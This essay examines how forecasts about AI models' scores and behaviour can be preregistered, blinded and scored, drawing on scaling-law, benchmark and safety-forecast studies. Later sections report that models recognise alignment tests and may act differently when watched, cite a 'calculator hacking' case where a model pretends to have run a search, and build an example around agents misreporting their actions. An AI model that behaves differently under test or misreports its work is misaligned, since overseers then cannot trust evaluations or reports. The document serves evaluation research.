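Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in a checklist for AI evaluations based on a review of 52 papers. They ask for one plan before anyone builds the test and another before anyone runs it. The second should state the hypotheses, the decision thresholds and how well the researchers expect the model to do compared with a baseline. Researchers should also commit to which results they will report, and later record any departures from the plan.

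Their database has a field for preregistration links, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may only mean that their sources do not record such links. The checklist also covers plans that a developer cannot publish, perhaps because they describe dangerous capabilities. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan. Anyone who later receives the plan can recalculate the code to check that the text has not changed.

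## Advance predictions about AI models that have been scored

Two of the best-known advance predictions about an AI model come from OpenAI, which made them while it was training GPT-4 and described them in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One concerned loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

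loss = a × C^b + c

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a sample of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models, which used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power OpenAI used. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss.

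The other prediction was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate before training finished. The prediction was accurate for the one group OpenAI published a graph for. OpenAI reported that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

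OpenAI kept its predictions inside the company until it had the results, so outsiders cannot check when it made those predictions or whether it made others that failed.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

OpenAI could extrapolate because it had trained a matched series of models, which few outsiders can afford to do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead. They collected the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks and found that three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. One of these, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself. They then predicted a model's success rate p on a harder task from its combined scores S:

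log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Under this formula, steady progress can look sudden. If each equal step in ability adds 2.2 to the left-hand side, the success rate goes from about 1% to 10%, then 50%, then 90%. Someone who had tested only the weakest models might think the skill was out of reach.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and report that it precisely predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps). But GPT-4's results already existed, so the team could have adjusted the method until it fitted them. They therefore published their fitted formulas and committed to reporting how accurate these were for future models. Anyone can do the same check by putting a new model's benchmark scores into the formulas. Because the method needs those scores, it cannot predict anything about a model that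 nobody has tested.

### Agents' scores in early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores from the date alone. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, taken from a website where people compare two models' answers, and then an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026, one for a simple agent set-up and one for the best reported set-up.

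Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who scored her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks, apparently on Cybench, and that the best models could exceed a score of 1 on RE-Bench. Anthropic had reported Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Result around the start of 2026 |
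|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | None | Above 1 |

The forecast for the best set-up was about six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on past models, its typical error was 9.5 points. Some of those tests looked only two months ahead, so these errors over eleven months are not surprising. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method did not allow for models that use more computing power to reason before answering.

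To score the forecasts for the simple set-up fairly, someone would have to run that set-up on newer models, because scores depend heavily on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up, when another team had reached 62% with the same model. The RE-Bench result in the table may also be partly due to a better set-up than the one used for the forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when models would score 1 on RE-Bench, the level of an expert's solution. Their best estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year before the best estimate. This was within the interval, but the interval was so wide that it was very unlikely to miss.

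Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score can mislead people about what models can do. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in its *Notes* that the software projects' maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the automatic tests.

### Forecasts that people registered in 2024

Cotra registered her forecasts for the end of 2025 in a public survey on 13 December 2024. She was too optimistic on almost every benchmark. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she answered, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from about 2% to 24%.

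Her revenue forecast was much too low. She predicted that the leading AI companies would be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025, and the survey's organisers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from the starting figure of $4.5 billion that the organisers gave her for 2024. A friend who looked into it thought $6.4 billion was closer, and the same growth rate from there would have given about $24 billion. Forecasters who predict growth from someone else's figure should therefore record the growth rate as well as the final number.

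The survey had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that as a group they were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 during that time. People who responded after the announcement knew about a big jump in scores that Cotra did not know about when she made her predictions. The organisers planned to compare answers from before and after the announcement, which they could do only because they knew when people had answered.

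### Forecasting a score from a description

Language models can also make forecasts. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of AI experiments, with dataset names and all results removed, and asked it to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Results to predict | Forecaster | Average error (points) | Average error from always guessing the mean |
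|---|---|---|---|
| 1,523 from papers published in 2025 | GPT-5 | 14.6 | 23.0 |
| 79 from brand-new papers | GPT-5 with web search | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 140 chosen for a comparison with people | GPT-5 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| The same 140 | Seven researchers | 19.6 | 21.7 |

The main risk was that GPT-5 might find the answer instead of predicting it. With its built-in web search, it could identify the source paper in roughly 70% of the cases Park and colleagues audited among older papers, so they replaced the built-in search with one that excluded those papers. For the new papers, they collected the forecasts in September 2025, before search engines had indexed the results, and discarded any forecast for which GPT-5 had found the paper. In Lambe's scheme, these were blind class C predictions.

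GPT-5 clearly did better than guessing, and better than six graduate students and a professor who each made 20 forecasts. Its average error was still large, at 14 points, so when it predicts 60%, the actual score could easily be 46% or 74%. When it was most confident, its average error fell to 9.9 points. Almost all the 2025 results were for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which were already well known. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can judge how hard a new test will be, but little evidence about whether it can predict the abilities of a new model.

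### Predicting when a skill will appear

Some skills appear quite suddenly during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when this would happen for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. A model with this skill that has seen "A B" earlier in a text will predict "B" when it sees "A" again. Before models learn induction, one of their components usually learns to keep track of the previous word. Howe used the strength of that component to predict when induction would appear.

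He trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, typically 975 steps after the warning sign. He then froze a rule predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the component's score reached 0.10. He tested this rule on new models in two blind tests, and a revised rule in another.

| What was new | Predicted time of appearance | Correct predictions |
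|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the training text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the warning came | 5 of 5 |

Howe changed the rule because it had failed in another experiment. When he halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, the gap between the warning and the skill more than doubled. Looking back over 80 runs, he noticed that the warning usually came about 84% of the way to the skill's appearance. He froze a new rule based on this proportion before the last test.

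The new rule is less precise than the old one. If the warning comes at step 5,500, the old rule predicts induction between steps 6,325 and 6,625, and the new rule predicts it between about 6,100 and 7,500, a range nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 models. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. In all five runs, however, induction appeared at between 1.16 and 1.23 times the step of the warning, so a much narrower range would also have been correct each time.

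Howe reports his registered failures as well:

- He built an artificial language in which keeping track of the previous word is useful in itself, and predicted that his rule would raise false alarms there. It did so for all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in copying repeated text, removed the false alarms.
- He expected his warning sign to rank the models better than a rule based on loss. The two ranked them equally well, but the loss rule gave only 50 steps' warning.
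- He expected the component to form even in models whose training text had no repetition, and it did not.
- In earlier experiments, a different warning sign had seemed to work 34,200 steps ahead. It failed on new runs because it had mostly detected changes that Howe himself had made to the training.

Howe's successes are more believable because he reported these failures, which a researcher who only wanted to impress would have left out. But he ran and scored all the tests himself, and kept the dated commitments in his own public code repository rather than with a third party. He acknowledges that his method is far from ready for frontier models. A company usually trains such a model only once, so it has no set of similar runs to work out the timing from. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows what the warning sign would be.

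### When the trend changes

Extrapolating a trend assumes that developers will keep improving models in much the same way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows what can happen when they don't. The study concerns how to compare models once they all get nearly full marks on a benchmark. The researchers had a language model compare how different models solved questions that they all got right, then used these comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder questions.

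For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline. The baseline was weak because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, with no allowance for progress. A simple trend line might also have beaten it. The researchers simulated the forecasts after the models had come out, so they did not have to commit to a method in advance.

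The judge did badly on mathematics in early 2025, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Its average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which it underestimated. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, still far higher than for the ordinary models.

The trend in pretraining loss has also changed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old trend for nine months from February 2026 would have meant predicting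 a fall of about 0.02. The new trend gives about 0.12, which is more than five years' progress at the old rate. The exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain because so few models came out after the change.

This is consistent with OpenAI's success with GPT-4, because OpenAI's 2023 formula predicted loss from computing power, for one training method, whereas METR fitted loss against release dates. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the initial stage of training, and that the delayed gains then arrived together. If that is right, people inside OpenAI might have foreseen the acceleration from their own experiments. Outsiders could not have tracked even the old trend, because OpenAI had not published the figures.

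Even a correct forecast of a model's loss would leave its abilities uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Loss does not reflect this stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models appeared while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly.

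### Scores and behaviour

Nearly all of these forecasters predicted how well models would perform, not whether they would be honest. The survey Cotra answered had 11 questions: five about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk categories for dangerous capabilities, one about revenue and one about public concern. Only one of Cotra's own forecasts for the end of 2026 is mainly about how AI systems will behave. She gives a 0.5% chance that some of them will permanently escape human control. Park and colleagues classed 63 of their 1,523 results from 2025 as safety benchmarks, and GPT-5's average error on these was 15.8 points, only slightly worse than its overall average. Thomas and colleagues' registered test on the next model came closer to a prediction about behaviour, but it concerned labelling mistakes, not deception.

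These examples are too few to show how rare predictions about honesty are, and developers may also make such predictions privately, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's scores. But there are practical reasons to expect fewer predictions about honesty than about benchmark scores. Forecasters can fit a curve to years of published benchmark results, whereas tests of honesty have fewer past results and involve more researcher degrees of freedom.

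Models' ability to recognise tests makes such predictions even harder to score. In November 2026 METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These models often notice that a situation looks fake. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will lie in 10% of test situations, and it lies in 3%. The model may be more honest than the forecaster expected, or it may have recognised more of the tests.

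## Which safeguards fit predictions about frontier models

A safeguard from medicine or physics will improve predictions about AI models only if three premises hold:

1. The people who make or score these predictions are open to the same distortion as the researchers who adopted the safeguard.
2. The safeguard acts on that distortion.
3. The conditions the safeguard needs are present.

Hiding the answer from graders does not stop a developer from publishing only its successful forecasts. A complete list of forecasts would reveal the omissions, but someone needs the authority to demand it, as the US government had with antidepressant trials.

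### Room to choose the answer

AI safety tests leave researchers many choices that can distort the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six leading models. Asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice typically changed measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras also found that detecting refusals with a keyword rule instead of an AI judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

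This shows only that researchers could steer their results. Psychologists have compared registered studies with unregistered ones in their own field, but Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". If he is right, there are too few registered AI tests to make the same comparison. The main reason to suspect that AI researchers distort their results is therefore that other scientists had similar freedom to steer theirs and often did. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer some answers.

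### OpenAI's registered forecasts of misbehaviour

OpenAI has registered forecasts of how often a model would misbehave. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the rate in real use between 7 and 21 days after release.

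The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the measurement period had ended. The team reports that no member looked at the results until 21 April. The April forecasts were blind class C predictions in Lambe's scheme.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other extrapolated from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They scored each forecast as follows:

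score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted rate, N is the number of replies and K is the number of bad ones. A lower score means the result was less surprising given the forecast. The table gives the p-values for the hypothesis that the simulation beat each simpler method.

| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against the usual tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
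| 20 April, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, results seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes. A programming error had made the forecasts from the usual tests less accurate, and somebody had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. That could easily be chance, and the team deserves credit for continuing to check after a good result. Because it disclosed every stage, readers can see how much the apparent success depended on these mistakes and a late change to the method.

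GPT-5.2's rates were hard to beat as predictions because GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in many ways. The simulation was more accurate than they were on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

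### What each safeguard needs

A dated commitment works best for people who cannot yet run the model. Outsiders cannot run it until its release, so Thomas and colleagues have researchers commit to a method and then wait for the next model. OpenAI's team could already run the finished GPT-5.4, so its forecasts tested whether a simulation predicts real use, not whether anyone had foreseen what training would produce.

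Researchers can easily keep a complete register of their own forecasts. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports whether each registered prediction passed, failed or could not be scored. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) contains 11 forecasts about models due within months, with a promise to report every outcome. But the researchers registered these forecasts internally, so readers cannot tell whether there were others. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each forecast doesn't solve this. A developer could publish hashes of ten forecasts, one for each rate from 1% to 10%, and later reveal only the one that came true.

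*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a rule that makes selective reporting less useful. Each test researchers start uses up part of a fixed allowance for false positives, even if they never finish it. If a total allowance of 5% is shared equally among ten tests, each has to reach significance at the 0.5% level, and abandoning nine doesn't relax the threshold for the tenth. The rule still requires someone to count the tests researchers start.

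Reviewers may not finish judging a method before a model's release, but they could approve a test once and let developers use it on several models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for outside vetting of its test methods, because the company sought outsiders' input only when it saw fit.

An independent custodian has to be free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It redacted nothing, and they kept all their conclusions. A company with a veto can still create publication bias, because readers never see the reviews it blocks. METR expects different terms in future.

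Researchers can disclose deviations from a registered plan with little effort and without anyone's permission. After registering his study, Gringras realised that one set of questions did not measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He added a new set in an addendum and kept the old one as a comparison. Without this disclosure, readers could not have known that he had changed the test.

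Outside predictors help show whether a forecast was difficult, since a developer's forecast has to beat their guesses to show any insight. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict how AI systems would answer questions from hidden benchmarks. The entry used Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate each system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. In a separate test on public benchmarks, three language models correctly picked the better of two systems 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer system. But on eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, Claude was only two points better than always picking the newer system.

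| Feature | What it acts on | What it needs | Is that present for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated commitment | Fitting the forecast to the result | A forecaster who has not seen the result | Yes for outsiders before release; often only partly for developers |
| Complete register | Reporting only successful forecasts | Someone who can demand every forecast | Not in general |
| Judgement of method before results | Choosing a test that gives the preferred answer | Time for review | Rarely before a release; more easily for a test used on many models |
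| Hidden answer | Grading or checking according to the result | Someone else to hold the answer | Yes for graders; not for a developer running the tests itself |
| Independent custodian | Altering or withholding a forecast | Access to the model and freedom to publish | Sometimes |
| Disclosed deviations | Changing the plan without saying so | A public plan and someone to compare it with the results | Yes, if the developer publishes the plan |
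| Outside predictors | Mistaking an easy forecast for insight | Enough public information | Yes for familiar benchmarks; less so for new ones |

### What is different about AI models

Developers test their models throughout training. A developer that predicts a model's honesty a week before training ends may already have measured it in a nearly finished version. The registration therefore needs to list every version the developer has tested and the results, much as researchers declare what they already know about an existing dataset.

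The developer can also change the model after making the forecast, whereas an engineer who predicts how far an embankment will sink usually can't change the clay to fit the prediction. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will lie in 4% of cases, finds that the rate is 9%, and trains the model further until it falls to 4%. The extra training is good for users, but the 4% result doesn't show that the developer understood its model. A forecast should therefore apply to one exact version of a model. If the developer changes that version, the register should keep the forecast and mark it as failed or lapsed.

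A model's behaviour can keep changing after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. One possible reason they give is that the model's standing instructions were updated. Anyone forecasting behaviour in real use therefore has to specify which dates the forecast covers and what happens if those instructions change.

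Releases are also few and closely related. If a developer expects its forecast ranges to contain the result 90% of the time but they do so only 60% of the time, four successive forecasts still have a 13% chance of all succeeding (0.6^4), so a year or more of releases might not reveal the overconfidence. Predicting 20 behaviours of one model provides less evidence than 20 independent forecasts would, because a single fault in the simulation can make many of them wrong.

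If a forecast is public, it may end up in the training data of the model it describes. The model could then learn the scenarios or the answer its developer expects. The developer can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the forecast, as Reuel and colleagues suggest for plans that must stay private, and revealing the text after the test. The developer should add a long string of random characters to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who knows the standard wording can calculate the hash for 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until one matches.

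Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, along with about 5% of real conversations. It raised the possibility less often without being asked. While doing the tasks, it explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

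*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one newer model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in an alignment test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

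These figures do not show how much recognition changes what models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an Anthropic audit in which 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer, or by how much. Forecasters can register separate predictions for tests and for real use, so that a correct prediction about one does not obscure a wrong prediction about the other. OpenAI's simulation makes predictions about real use more practical, since GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

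### Predicting tests that the developer cannot run

Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, wants to measure how well developers understand their models. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, calls his proposal a prediction evaluation. He gives the example of a regulator that has to approve a model before release:

1. The developer submits the model and the results of its own tests.
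2. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind, but with more varied tasks.
3. It describes them to the developer, which works under supervision so that it cannot run them.
4. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with what the model does.

If the developer predicts badly, the regulator might require more tests, closer monitoring or a delay, because a developer that cannot predict the results of slightly different tests probably cannot predict how the model will behave with millions of users.

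Chan suggests that accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions would be a bad sign. But high accuracy isn't necessarily a good sign, because if the model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, a developer that always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. Chan's other standard handles this better. It compares the developer's predictions with those of an independent group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Shan and colleagues' results suggest that a language model could join that group at little cost, at least for familiar kinds of test.

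A regulator would worry most about developers that underestimate a dangerous ability, but if it penalised only underestimates, developers would learn to predict the worst every time. Chan suggests also grading developers' reasoning, or penalising those that repeatedly overestimate.

He is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth running, because it may be that nobody can predict test results well, or that all developers predict them about equally well. Either would be useful to learn once, but there would then be little reason to keep testing each developer. Park and colleagues found that exact scores are hard to predict from a description but that comparisons between two tests are easier, so asking which of two tasks a model will fail more often may be better than asking for a percentage.

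*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* proposes a stricter requirement that developers predict a model's outputs on new prompts for each attempt, possibly at regular points during training. Predictions during training would catch surprises earlier, but the custodian would need access to an unfinished commercial product.

### A forecast of 4%

Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will misreport its actions in 4% of 500 scenarios, with a range of 2% to 8%. In each scenario, the model does office or programming work in which something goes wrong, such as a file going missing, and then writes a report. A misreport is a false statement about what the model did, such as claiming to have run a check it skipped. An outside custodian writes the scenarios, keeps them secret from the developer and runs the model on them.

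Before the test, the developer registers:

- the exact version of the model, its standing instructions and its settings, with a hash that would reveal any change to the files
- the definition of a misreport, with borderline examples
- its forecast of 20 misreports, with a 90% chance that the number will be between 10 and 40
- the previous model's rate, 7%, as a comparison
- every related test it has run, including on partly trained versions
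- rules for failed runs and for correcting the graders' mistakes.

*EnvOS* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computers, has a strict rule for failed runs. The researchers could replace a run if the AI provider rejected it or the agent never received the intended input, but only up to a fixed number of times. Running out of permitted steps counted as a failure. Without such a rule, a developer could call an embarrassing run a technical fault and ask for another.

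The custodian also runs the previous model on all 500 scenarios, removes model names and other obvious clues from the transcripts, and gives the graders both sets in random order. This makes it harder for a grader who expects the new model to be more honest to grade it leniently. Writing style might still reveal the model, so the graders also guess which one produced each transcript. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

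Anyone who sees the graders' marks could still keep a running count of misreports. The custodian therefore adds 200 transcripts whose correct labels it knows, much as physicists in Sudbury added a secret number of neutrons. Of these transcripts, 70 contain a misreport, but everyone except the custodian knows only that the number is between 40 and 100.

Suppose the graders flag 133 transcripts in total. The developer can guess that about 35 came from the previous model, which leaves 98 from the new model and the added transcripts. The new model could therefore have anywhere from 0 to about 58. Nobody can tell whether the forecast is succeeding, so nobody can argue for a narrower definition of a misreport because it is failing. The custodian then reveals the breakdown:

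| Transcripts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 500 | 29 |
| Previous model | 500 | 36 |
| Added, with a misreport | 70 | 66 |
| Added, without a misreport | 130 | 2 |

The added transcripts also show how accurate the graders were. They caught 94.3% of the known misreports and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the honest reports. The custodian can use these figures to correct the new model's rate of 5.8%:

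(0.058 − 0.015) / (0.943 − 0.015) ≈ 0.046

Both 5.8% and 4.6% are within the developer's range, but so is the previous model's 7%. A forecaster who expected no change would have looked right too. Under the scoring formula that Williams and colleagues used, the 4% forecast beats the 7% comparison only if there are 26 misreports or fewer. The developer therefore loses on the raw count of 29 but wins on the corrected count of about 23. If it hadn't registered the correction, it could have decided whether to apply one after seeing which count favoured its forecast.

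The corrected rate also depends heavily on how many of the 130 honest reports the graders wrongly flagged. If they had flagged none, it would be 6.2%, and if they had flagged four, it would be 3.0%. The custodian would need many more honest transcripts to measure the graders' error rate properly. It also has to choose transcripts with clear labels, and graders probably make more mistakes on ambiguous ones.

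The developer could still write similar scenarios, measure the rate privately and register the result as a forecast. It could also register different forecasts with several custodians, or withdraw the model if private tests look bad. If the custodian has to run the model on the developer's servers, the developer can read both the scenarios and the model's answers in its logs. Preventing this would require running a copy of the model on a computer the developer doesn't control. And if the model recognises the scenarios as tests, even a perfect forecast may be a poor guide to how often the model will mislead real users.

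### Running more tests instead

Chan raises a simpler alternative, in which a developer that is unsure how its model will behave skips the predictions and runs a wider range of tests. If the model behaves safely in all of them, the developer may be justified in trusting it, even if some results were surprising.

Shan and colleagues' results support this view. Before a system had answered any questions, their estimate of its accuracy was about as good as one based on four to eight of its graded answers. After about seven answers, starting with their estimate made almost no difference. In the constructed example, 25 misreports in 500 scenarios would give a rate of 5.00%, and giving the 4% forecast the weight of four extra answers would change that to 4.99%. If the only goal is to know the rate, money is better spent on scenarios than on forecasts.

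Running more tests of the same kind cannot reveal a fault that they all share. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. Simulating ten times as many conversations would have made their estimate more precise, but it would still have been wrong. They discovered the fault by comparing a forecast with real use. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

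Tests can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Anthropic researchers have tried to forecast such rare behaviour from much smaller tests. They found that the risk from the most dangerous queries rises in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, and they extrapolated that pattern to the scale of real use. A developer that relies on this kind of extrapolation is already making a prediction, and registering it would take little extra work.
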